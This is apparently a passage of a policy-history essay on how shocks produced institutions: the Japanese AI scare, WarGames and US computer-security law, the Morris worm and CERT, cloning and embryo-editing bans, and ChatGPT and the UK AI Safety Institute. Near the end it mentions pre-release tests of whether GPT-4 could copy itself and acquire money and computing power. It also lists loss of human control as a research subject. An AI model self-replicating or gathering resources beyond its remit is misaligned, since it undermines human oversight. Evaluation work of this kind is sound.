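Japan was a serious competitor in chips, but the fear that it would take over AI was mistaken. Roland and Shiman report that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew during the decade of the Strategic Computing programme. They give some of the credit to the programme and some to MCC, the chip and computer makers, Microsoft and even the entertainment industry. They note that some supporters of the programme thought the Japanese had taken the wrong approach from the start. If so, the United States would have kept its lead in AI without a special response.

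Cooper, who was unusually well placed to judge, thought at the time that the Japanese threat was minor, and he invoked it because it persuaded Congress. This is a problem for the defence that the fear was reasonable even though it was mistaken. That defence supposes that officials in 1983 gave Japan a one in ten chance of dominating the computer industry. A billion dollars over ten years might then have been a fair price for reducing the risk, just as house insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down.

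A useful test of these responses is whether their results were worth having whatever Japan did. The 1984 Act removed a legal risk that would have discouraged joint research even if ICOT had never existed. Trained engineers and links between universities and companies were also useful regardless of Japan's progress. A crash programme to build thinking machines before Japan did made much less sense if Japan was not close to building any. An institution that measures a danger would do well on this test, because it can be useful even if it finds that the danger is small.

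Exaggeration also did harm. To get funding from Congress, DARPA had to offer a robot scout and an assistant for pilots. When these did not arrive, a respectable research programme looked like a failure. The field then went through another "AI winter", a period in which interest and funding collapse after high expectations. Strategic Computing was only one of the causes, but Brooks had warned that the programme was overemphasising "the glamorous and speculative".

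None of the responses seems to have ended because Japan had failed. When the Fifth Generation project wound down in 1992, Alvey had already ended and DARPA had changed direction. MCC continued for another eight years. The 1984 Act is still in force, and Congress extended it in 1993 to cover joint production and in 2004 to cover organisations that set technical standards.

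## WarGames, the Morris worm and computer-security institutions

While DARPA was asking Congress for money to build smarter computers, other American officials were learning how easily outsiders could break into the government's existing ones. The film *WarGames* alerted the president to the problem in 1983, and the Morris worm, a program written by a student, alerted nearly everyone on the early internet in 1988. Neither event killed anyone. The institutions that followed were mainly for safety, whereas those that followed Sputnik and the Fifth Generation project were mostly for doing things faster.

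### The president's question

In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a computer belonging to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) reconstructs what happened next from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. The following Wednesday, Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks. He put down his notes, described the plot in detail, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him, "the problem is much worse than you think".

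Vessey could answer so quickly because specialists had known about the problem for years. In April 1967 Willis Ware, head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, wrote a paper about the risks of the planned ARPANET. He warned that once people could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could get in and roam at will. Vessey passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and that those countries could one day do the same to American ones.

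Ware had also helped the film's writers, who doubted that anyone could dial into a NORAD computer. He told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Through the film, Reagan was therefore hearing a warning that officials had neglected for 16 years.

On 17 September 1984, 15 months after asking his question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the first national policy on computer security. It put the Secretary of Defense in charge of carrying out the policy and made the director of the NSA "national manager", with power to approve security standards. The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), instructed officials to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies, and the NSA needed permission from the head of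 a department before examining its facilities. This is narrower than Kaplan's account, in which the NSA became responsible for securing all the country's computers, including those of businesses and private individuals.

### How much the film mattered

An early draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with an internal CIA cover note. According to the note, a working group first met on 29 August 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question, to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The NSA had prepared the draft. Neither document mentions the film. The note says that including computers greatly changed the scope of the policy, and that the NSA's role was controversial.

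The new material on computers fits the idea that Reagan's question started the work, but the NSA had its own reasons to want that material. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* also credits the film, but it relies on Kaplan's book, so it adds no independent evidence. Most likely, NSA specialists already knew roughly what policy they wanted, and the president's interest helped them get it sooner.

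Congress was also reacting to the real case of the 414s, a group of young hackers named after Milwaukee's telephone area code, whom the FBI tracked down that same summer. *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos National Laboratory, mentions several days of hearings in 1983 on the 414s and other hackers, and six House bills on computer crime. Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, chaired hearings that autumn. His subcommittee's report for the House Committee on Science and Technology, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), complained that the news media concentrated on hackers when the greatest threat came from authorized users.

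In October 1984 Congress passed the first federal computer crime law, which made it illegal to enter certain computers without authorisation, including some that held national security or financial data. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 extended the law to people who broke into computers used by the government or banks, or across state lines, and caused losses of at least $1,000 by damaging data or shutting out legitimate users. The film and the 414s may have helped the first law to pass, but they did not inspire it. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a September 1982 hearing on an earlier bill, more than eight months before *WarGames* opened.

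### Congress takes the job from the military

At first NSDD-145 had some support outside the Pentagon. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, called the directive a positive step in its 1985 testimony, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies*. That year GAO surveyed 25 computer systems at 17 civilian agencies and found every one of them vulnerable.

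The main objection was to military control of civilian information. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) notes that 12 of the 22 voting members of the directive's policy committee came from defence or intelligence agencies. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, told the House committee that the NSA had a "tendency to classify everything". In October 1986 John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, added to these concerns with a policy that created a category of "sensitive but unclassified" information. Critics feared that he might extend it to government contractors. His successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987 after negotiating with House committees.

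Glickman introduced the law that followed, although Kaplan and *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy organisation EPIC, both credit Brooks for it. An earlier version of Glickman's bill had failed to get the two-thirds vote it needed in the previous Congress. The House passed the new bill in June 1987 and the Senate in December, and Reagan signed it on 8 January 1988.

The U.S. Congress' *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) gave a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, the job of writing security standards for federal computers that held sensitive but unclassified information. The bureau, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had to use the NSA's technical guidelines only where it judged them suitable. Federal agencies had to train their staff and write a security plan for each sensitive system. *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data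 Rules* (Agres, 1988) quotes a lobbyist for information companies who called the law "a tremendous step forward". In July 1990, President George H. W. Bush replaced NSDD-145 with a directive limited to national security systems.

The military arrangement that followed *WarGames* therefore lasted less than six years, and less than four for civilian agencies. Congress's correction lasted longer but did little at first. GAO's *Governmentwide Planning Process Had Limited Impact* (1990) based that conclusion on a review of ten civilian agencies' planning under the law.

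### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, computers at American universities and laboratories began to slow down. The Morris worm was copying itself from machine to machine. It exploited flaws in two widely used programs, guessed weak passwords, and entered computers that let users of certain other machines log in without a password. It also kept reinfecting machines, which left them too busy to do their normal work.

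Robert Morris, a graduate student in computer science, wrote the worm and released it deliberately. Slayton and Clarke (2020) report in *Trusting Infrastructure* that he had meant it as a harmless experiment, so the disruption was in that sense an accident.

GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) is the best official account of the damage. The worm destroyed no files, revealed no passwords and did not reach classified systems. The main losses were computing time and the hours staff spent removing it. Press reports said that it had infected about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet, and people still repeat this figure. It reportedly came from taking an estimate that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected and applying it to the whole network, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable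 machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated that the worm had infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers and cost between $100,000 and $10 million.

Experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it erase files, or alter them without anyone noticing for weeks. The worm was therefore close to a near miss, though it did some harm. People could dismiss *WarGames* as fiction, but in November 1988 the worm exposed a real weakness to system managers at most of the country's major research centres by infecting their machines.

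They also found that nobody was in charge. Users did not know whom to tell, and many sites disconnected from the internet, which protected them but cut them off from news of a fix. One warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach nearby MIT, according to papers attached to the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988). More than 75 researchers and administrators met on 8 November to review the attack. They concluded that an "old boy network" of computer scientists had beaten the worm with little help from government staff, and recommended a central place to report problems and get solutions.

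### CERT: five people and a telephone

William Scherlis, a computer scientist at DARPA, proposed a National Computer Infection Action Team in a memo to the agency's head. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, then ran into Larry Druffel on 14 November, 12 days after the worm appeared. Druffel headed the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and they agreed to start the team there. On 6 December DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which received its first call that night.

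Slayton and Clarke describe the arrangement as "a handshake agreement". Richard Pethia, a manager at the institute, ran the new coordination centre, and by the end of the first week he had found four colleagues to work on it part-time. Some of the early staff knew nothing about computer security. They answered the phone day and night, wrote down the details and passed them to people who could help. More than 100 outside specialists agreed to be on call.

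CERT also collected reports of flaws, encouraged software makers to repair them and told users how to protect themselves. GAO reported that CERT "has no authority", so it could recommend repairs but not require them. Its budget was also insecure. CERT's staff expected to rely on DARPA for three to five years, until internet users valued the service enough for someone else to pay.

The Pentagon had a larger plan. A team of senior officials, who also met on 14 November, wanted a national coordination centre under the NSA and NIST, modelled on DARPA's effort. Carlucci, by then Secretary of Defense, had to ask the Commerce and Justice Departments to cooperate. On 12 December, six days after CERT began taking calls, his deputy's office was still passing round comments on the draft press release.

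### From one team to many

DARPA (1988) called CERT a "prototype" for similar groups elsewhere, and others soon copied it. The Department of Energy began setting up its own team in February 1989. According to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), the Defense Communications Agency created another because users of the military's unclassified network had no central source of security fixes.

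Separate teams could still duplicate each other's work. In October 1989 a worm with an anti-nuclear message spread through DECnet, a different network. Researchers at several sites analysed it independently, and small mistakes kept them from realising that they were all studying the same worm. In 1990 CERT and ten other teams formed an alliance, which they renamed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST, in 1992. A new team could join only if a member nominated it and two-thirds of the steering committee approved, because members had to trust one another with details of unrepaired flaws.

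FIRST was slow to become international. Nine of the original 11 teams belonged to the US government, and 42 of the 59 members in September 1996 were still American. Later teams often formed after local shocks. Denmark's research network formed one in 1991, after two Danish hackers tried to get into NASA's computers. Hackers used machines at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites, and in 1992 the universities concluded that they needed a team. The Australian government refused to pay for it, so the universities started it themselves with very little money.

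### Why CERT was so quick

CERT passes the timing and content tests more clearly than NASA did. Its founders agreed on it within two weeks, and it dealt with exactly the coordination failure the Morris worm had exposed. The worm mattered less in the long run, because the DECnet worm came only 11 months later and would probably have led to something similar. Morris seems to have brought the first response team forward by about a year.

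CERT is also a partial exception to Kingdon's view that solutions usually have to exist before the window opens. Nobody seems to have been campaigning for such a team in October 1988, but it was simple enough to design in a few days. The funding and the host organization, which would have been harder to create, already existed. DARPA paid for much of the network and could spend money on protecting it without a new law. The Software Engineering Institute, which DARPA already sponsored, had offices, staff and contacts in industry. CERT also had a narrow task, answering calls and putting people in touch with one another, which nobody had much reason to oppose.

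The Computer Security Act, by contrast, took two and a half years from Glickman's first bill to Reagan's signature. Congress had to decide whether the military or civilians would control government information, and an informal agreement could not settle that question. The difference supports Leicht's argument that advisory bodies meet less resistance than laws with enforceable duties. CERT is good evidence for premise 5, that such shocks produce institutions that serve safety, provided that a body with no power over anyone counts as such an institution.

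### What nobody had to fix

In its 1989 report, GAO found three weaknesses: no central body for internet security, careless practices at many sites, and slow repair of faulty software. CERT helped with the first, but GAO thought this was not enough and asked the president's science adviser to set up a group of federal agencies to make security policy for the whole internet. Careless practices were harder to change because many system managers were researchers who did the job part-time. One study had found that up to 30% of passwords could be guessed by trying simple variations on the account name.

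Faulty software was the hardest problem to solve. More than a month after the worm, several companies had reportedly still not supplied repairs for the two flaws it had used. Officials at one large company said that for each repair they had to prepare about 12 versions, check that none created a new flaw, and send them to thousands of customers, which could cost millions of dollars. Meanwhile, intruders were using a third flaw to enter computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation. The University of California, Berkeley, had sent out a repair for its own version of the software in October. Livermore installed it where it could, but some of its machines came from another supplier that had not yet produced a repair. Mitre had the repair but overlooked one computer when installing it.

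Slayton and Clarke point to an economic cause. Buyers cannot easily tell whether a computer system is secure, so companies gain little by spending heavily on security. None of the measures of the 1980s changed this. In 1984 Glickman's subcommittee suggested only that industry develop its own certification scheme and voluntary standards. The crime laws punished intruders, and GAO doubted that the 1986 act covered every kind of worm, although a jury convicted Morris under it in 1990. The Computer Security Act applied to federal systems and expressly gave agencies no power to regulate privately owned information. CERT could tell a company about a dangerous flaw, but the company decided whether and when to repair it.

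## Dolly the sheep, the CRISPR-edited babies and biotechnology rules

Two later surprises in biology led mostly to prohibitions and committees, whereas the computer-security bodies of the 1980s could advise companies but rarely forbid them anything. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, and in November 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. People mainly worried that scientists had crossed a moral line or soon would. Neither announcement put any country ahead in a race that others wanted to win.

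### A sheep from an udder cell

Dolly was born on 5 July 1996 at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh. Ian Wilmut's team removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's genes, from a sheep's egg and replaced it with the nucleus of an udder cell from an adult sheep. Another sheep carried the resulting embryo. Dolly was in effect the identical twin, born years later, of the sheep that supplied the udder cell.

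Biologists had been moving nuclei out of embryonic and fetal cells for more than 40 years, but many doubted that specialised adult cells could restart development. Dolly showed that an egg can "reprogram" the genes of an adult mammal's cell. Fertility clinics already knew how to handle human eggs and implant embryos, so it seemed that someone could soon clone a living adult human.

Cloning a person proved much harder than people expected. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. The Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) describes an American company's attempt in 2001 to clone human embryos, none of which grew beyond six cells. In 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a sect, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never released the genetic tests it had promised. Chinese scientists did not announce the first monkeys cloned by the technique used for Dolly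 until 2018, and nobody has yet shown that they have cloned a person.

### Clinton's commission

The Observer broke the story on 23 February 1997. The next day President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission to study the ethics and law of human cloning within 90 days. On 4 March he also barred federal agencies from funding human cloning, because his administration had found what he called "loopholes" in the existing limits on embryo research (White House (1997) remarks). Palca (1997), in *Clinton And Cloning*, called the order pre-emptive, since no federal project was trying to clone humans. Harold Varmus, head of the National Institutes of Health, told reporters that the order should calm fears about "nightmarish possibilities that are extremely unlikely" (Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*).

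The commission delivered *Cloning Human Beings* (1997) on 9 June, 105 days after the request. It worked this quickly partly because it already existed, much as NASA opened quickly because it inherited NACA's staff. The commission advised Congress, in the report's final chapter, *Recommendations of the Commission*, to forbid anyone to create a child by cloning. It wanted the law to expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, and not to restrict research on animals, cells and DNA.

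Its members agreed on a ban because cloning was unsafe. They left open whether cloning would still be wrong if it became safe, because the religious thinkers they consulted disagreed. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation then called RAFI, complained that the members had reduced a broad moral debate to a question of safety. It also considered the proposed ban almost meaningless, because the ban would only stop people from implanting cloned embryos in women. On the day he received the report, Clinton sent Congress a bill for a similar ban.

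### Bans abroad

Other governments also built on work they had already begun. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, had been drafting a declaration on the human genome since 1993. The version its members adopted in November 1997 was not binding, but it named human reproductive cloning as a practice contrary to human dignity. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned with human rights, went further in January 1998, when it opened for signature a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another. The protocol binds only the countries that ratify it, and Britain and Germany never signed.

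Britain passed its own law in 2001, but Dolly was only a distant cause. Since 1990 a British regulator had licensed fertility treatment and embryo research, and ministers believed its powers covered cloning. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that they did not, because the 1990 law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act within three weeks. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. It did not ban research on cloned embryos, which the regulator later licensed at the University of Newcastle.

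Dolly's effect on these texts easily passes the timing and content tests. The counterfactual test is harder to pass because other teams cloned mice and cattle in 1998, so a similar alarm would probably have arisen within a year or two without Dolly.

### Why Congress never passed a ban

The United States still has no federal law that directly forbids cloning babies. Almost nobody in Congress defended the practice, but members disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Some scientists wanted to clone human embryos, grow them for a few days and extract stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue. If the embryo were cloned from a patient's cell, the patient's immune system might accept the new tissue. But extracting the stem cells destroys the embryo, and people who believe that life begins at conception regard that as killing.

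No member of Congress sponsored Clinton's bill in 1997. Then in January 1998 Richard Seed, a Chicago scientist, announced that he would clone a human being and already had eight volunteers. Six more cloning bills were introduced within weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service. One, by the Republicans Kit Bond, Bill Frist and Trent Lott, would have banned any use of the cloning technique on human cells. According to the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health policy, this would in practice have blocked research on even the earliest embryos. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record for 11 February, the American Cancer Society agreed that human cloning should not proceed but urged senators to oppose the bill because it might punish cancer researchers.

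Four votes between 1998 and 2007 show the pattern.

| Year | Chamber | What the bill would have banned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Senate | Using the cloning technique on human cells | 42–54 on ending debate, which needed 60 |
| 2001 | House | Creating any cloned human embryo | Passed 265–162, no vote in the Senate |
| 2003 | House | The same | Passed, no vote in the Senate |
| 2007 | House | Implanting cloned embryos, but not research on them | Failed 204–213 |

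The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* reports that anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives lobbied for the broad ban in 1998, while the biotechnology industry and medical researchers lobbied for a narrow Democratic alternative. The Center thinks no other constituency was visibly involved.

Each side preferred no law to the other side's law. Opponents of embryo research thought a narrow ban was worse than nothing, because it would let scientists create cloned embryos but not let the embryos develop into babies. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, which opposes all human cloning, notes that critics called such bills "clone-and-kill" laws. Supporters of research thought a broad ban would sacrifice possible treatments to prevent births that hardly anyone was attempting. CBHD's *To Clone or Not to Clone*, an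 account by the executive director of President George W. Bush's bioethics council, explains that no bill could move forward because cloning for babies and cloning for research had become linked. In 2002 the council unanimously favoured banning cloned babies but split 10 to 7 over a four-year pause on cloning for research.

Both sides could wait because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had claimed authority over human cloning in 1998. It told medical ethics boards in a letter that anyone wanting to clone a person would need its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. States also passed their own laws. By The New Atlantis's count, seven banned all human cloning and ten banned only cloning to produce children.

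### The treaty that became a declaration

The same dispute prevented a treaty against reproductive cloning, which France and Germany proposed in 2001. The UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider it, but by 2003 there were two rival plans. Costa Rica wanted to ban all human cloning and had the support of the United States, Italy and about 40 other countries. Belgium led a smaller group, including Britain, China and Japan, that wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country set its own rules on cloning for research.

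In November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* records that the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Many supporters of the Belgian plan voted for delay, apparently because they preferred no treaty to a total ban.

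Governments gave up on a treaty the following year and settled for a non-binding declaration. The General Assembly adopted it in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that thinks research cloning respects human dignity can read the wording as permission. Britain's ambassador called it "an ambiguous declaration" that might sow confusion about the research (Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*). Of the two countries that had proposed the treaty, Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it.

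Britain could legislate against cloned babies because it had already settled the question of embryo research in 1990. Congress and the UN tried to do both in the same text, so agreement on banning cloned babies was not enough. Each proposal also had to define what would remain legal.

### He Jiankui's twins

CRISPR is a tool for changing genes. A guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen place in a cell's DNA, and the enzyme cuts the DNA there. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly, which can disable a gene. Scientists can also supply a template for the cell to copy during the repair. When doctors use CRISPR on a patient's blood or liver, the patient's children normally don't inherit the change. A change to an early embryo can reach every cell, including future eggs and sperm, so later generations may inherit it.

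He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team fertilised the women's eggs in a laboratory and used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. News of the work broke on 25 November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, where he defended it. One woman had already given birth to twin girls.

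Scientists condemned the experiment, partly because the technique was so new, as NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025) explains. The embryos had no disease to correct, and doctors already had safer ways to keep a father from passing on HIV. CRISPR can also cut in the wrong place, or edit only some of an embryo's cells, producing what is called a mosaic. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so the test may miss errors in the rest.

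Dolly had only raised the possibility of cloning people, but He Jiankui's gene editing exposed children to unknown risks. His experiment still counts as a non-catastrophic shock because nobody has shown that the editing injured the twins, though any harm might take decades to appear.

### China writes it into law

Since 2003 China had forbidden clinics to alter the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, but the rule carried no specific criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court therefore convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan.

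In 2019, legislators began filling the gap by adding an article to the civil code they were already drafting. It required research on human genes and embryos to obey the law, respect ethics and do no harm to health, and the code took effect in January 2021. That March, an amendment to the criminal law made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. National rules issued in 2023 extended ethics review from hospitals to universities and research institutes, and guidelines published in 2024 ruled out clinical research that edits embryos, eggs or sperm.

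The Chinese response passes the content test unusually well because the new crime covers almost exactly what He Jiankui did. China would have adopted the civil code without the scandal, but it probably would not have included an article on genes and embryos so soon.

### Committees and calls for a pause

International bodies could only advise. In December 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee, which in July 2021 published a framework for governing genome editing. Its recommendations included a registry of studies and a way to report unsafe or illegal research, but WHO cannot punish a laboratory that ignores them.

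Meanwhile, the American national academies of science and medicine and Britain's Royal Society had formed a commission of their own. In 2020 it concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make the intended changes without causing others. The commission found it "difficult to envision" a way to check every cell of an embryo before implanting it. But it did not recommend a permanent ban, and it described how a country might begin to allow embryo editing, starting with serious single-gene diseases and couples who had little or no chance of having an unaffected child. Few couples meet those conditions. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites the commission's estimate of up to 200 couples in India who would be certain to pass on one inherited blood disorder, and a 2019 study that found fewer than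 a dozen relevant births a year in the United States.

Others wanted a formal pause. In March 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, asked governments to promise not to allow edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Governments made no such collective promise. In May 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium because they thought understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade".

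Since December 2015, a clause of about 100 words in the annual US spending law has forbidden the FDA to consider any application for a trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. No such trial can begin without FDA review, so the clause effectively bans them. He Jiankui's announcement came later and cannot have caused the ban, but it may have helped to save it. A House subcommittee dropped the clause in 2019, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The ban lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clause is again in the bill for fiscal year 2027, which the House passed in June 2026.

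### Companies return to the idea

In 2025 several start-ups began to pursue embryo editing openly. Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur whose company was first called Manhattan Project and then Manhattan Genomics, told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". According to a WIRED article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Manhattan Genomics soon closed after a dispute between its founders, and a competitor, Bootstrap Bio, had already stopped work. In March 2026 Tie founded another company, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and within the law. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that by September Origin Genomics was trying to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

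Another company, Preventive, has looked abroad. A Wall Street Journal reporter told KQED that it was considering the United Arab Emirates, where editing embryos is legal. CRISPR has also improved, and newer versions can change single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. In June 2026 a team at Columbia University reported using such methods on human embryos, but wrote that clinical use "remains premature" (Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*).

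Some people promoting embryo editing want to do more than prevent disease. At a 2025 conference in Berkeley, Max Berry, a biologist and company founder, argued that couples with inherited diseases can usually screen their embryos rather than edit them, so the real use of editing is enhancement, such as making children taller or cleverer. Experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence much, since it depends on very many genes.

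### Was it the lack of a rival?

Congress responded to Sputnik by paying for rockets, laboratories and science teaching, while governments responded to Dolly and the twins mostly by writing prohibitions and appointing committees. The obvious explanation is that no country wanted to catch up, because no government thought its prestige or security depended on cloning people. He Jiankui's own government prosecuted him.

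The dispute over stem cells supports this explanation. Cloning for research promised treatments, and opponents of a broad American ban warned that patients would miss cures developed overseas. Some governments funded this research. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, including research on cloned embryos, mainly because President Bush had restricted federal funding. Part of the argument that began with Dolly therefore led to an acceleration institution.

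But the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), suggests that demand mattered at least as much as rivalry. In July 1978 many people thought doctors had crossed a moral line, and no country was racing another to do it. A federal ethics board decided in 1979 that IVF research was acceptable, but the government never adopted its report and dissolved the board the next year. The rules still required the board's review, so federal money for the research stayed blocked until 1993. Yet many infertile couples wanted IVF, private American clinics carried on, and Britain chose to license it. By 2023 IVF accounted for about 96,000 American births a year.

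If demand is the deciding factor, Dolly and the twins are weaker evidence for premise 5, that such shocks produce institutions that serve safety. Governments banned cloning babies when almost nobody was able or willing to do it. Proposed bans failed in Congress and at the UN when they would have set back researchers and patients. Clinton's funding order disrupted the least, since it cancelled no projects.

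The objection is less convincing for China's criminal law, which has a real penalty and followed a real offence. A ban that restricts almost no one at first can also restrict more people later. The American spending clause stopped almost no one when Congress first passed it, but companies now have investors and a product they hope to sell, and at least one has considered going abroad. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise the clause before the company closed. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, thinks the clause has "held a line" and given people time to debate. Such a ban would probably have been harder to pass after an industry had formed to oppose it.

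## ChatGPT, the AI safety institutes and the summits

AI was already an industry when ChatGPT appeared, whereas governments banned reproductive cloning of humans before it became a business. The British government, which founded the first AI safety institute, depended on AI companies for access to their models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the institute in November 2023 at the first of a series of international summits.

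### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 13 March 2023 | Britain announces a taskforce on foundation models, in a review of foreign and defence policy |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much more capable model |
| Late March | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| 24 April | The taskforce receives its first £100 million |
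| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | Company heads and researchers sign a statement on the risk of extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, becomes the taskforce's chair |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute |

The British taskforce grew into the safety institute, but ministers first wanted it to speed up Britain's use of foundation models. These are AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, trained on so much data that people can use them for many different tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* made the taskforce responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability" and cited research suggesting that the technology could triple productivity growth. Ministers planned to spend the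 money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised to prioritise safety, mainly so that the public and businesses would trust AI enough to adopt it.

The pause letter had come out about a month before that announcement. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised it, and the signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so, and the April plans for the taskforce show little sign of the letter's influence.

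The government's language changed in May. At the start of the month Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 24 May Sunak and the three company heads discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Six days later, all three signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME credits such warnings and AI's rapid progress with provoking a reaction in capitals around the world. Sunak, though, was discussing existential threats before the statement appeared.

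Hogarth had warned in the Financial Times that April about a race to build "God-like AI". When he became chair, safety research became the taskforce's main job until the summit. The companies also promised it "early or priority access" to their models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and made it the AI Safety Institute in November. The April announcement contradicts the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter written just after the summit, which maintains that the body's purpose "has always been the same" under all three names.

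### How much was due to ChatGPT?

The institute passes the timing test. Ministers announced the taskforce less than four months after ChatGPT's release and the day before GPT-4's, so neither GPT-4 nor the later open letters can explain why the taskforce was created. The April announcement names ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples of the technology the taskforce was set up to address.

The content test has a different result. ChatGPT's first users worried mostly about cheating, false answers and jobs, whereas the institute's first subjects were misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of human control. In 2022, ChatGPT was not much use for planning a cyberattack and could not escape human control. The institute's subjects came from researchers who had been thinking for years about more powerful systems. Some had already tried the method the institute would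 use. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire money and computing power.

Without ChatGPT, a similar alarm would probably have come within months. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and would surely have released it in some form. But the alarm alone would not have produced the British institute. People in every rich country could use ChatGPT, yet at the end of 2023 only Britain had a well-funded government body for testing such models. The United States had announced an institute, but Congress had not given it any money.

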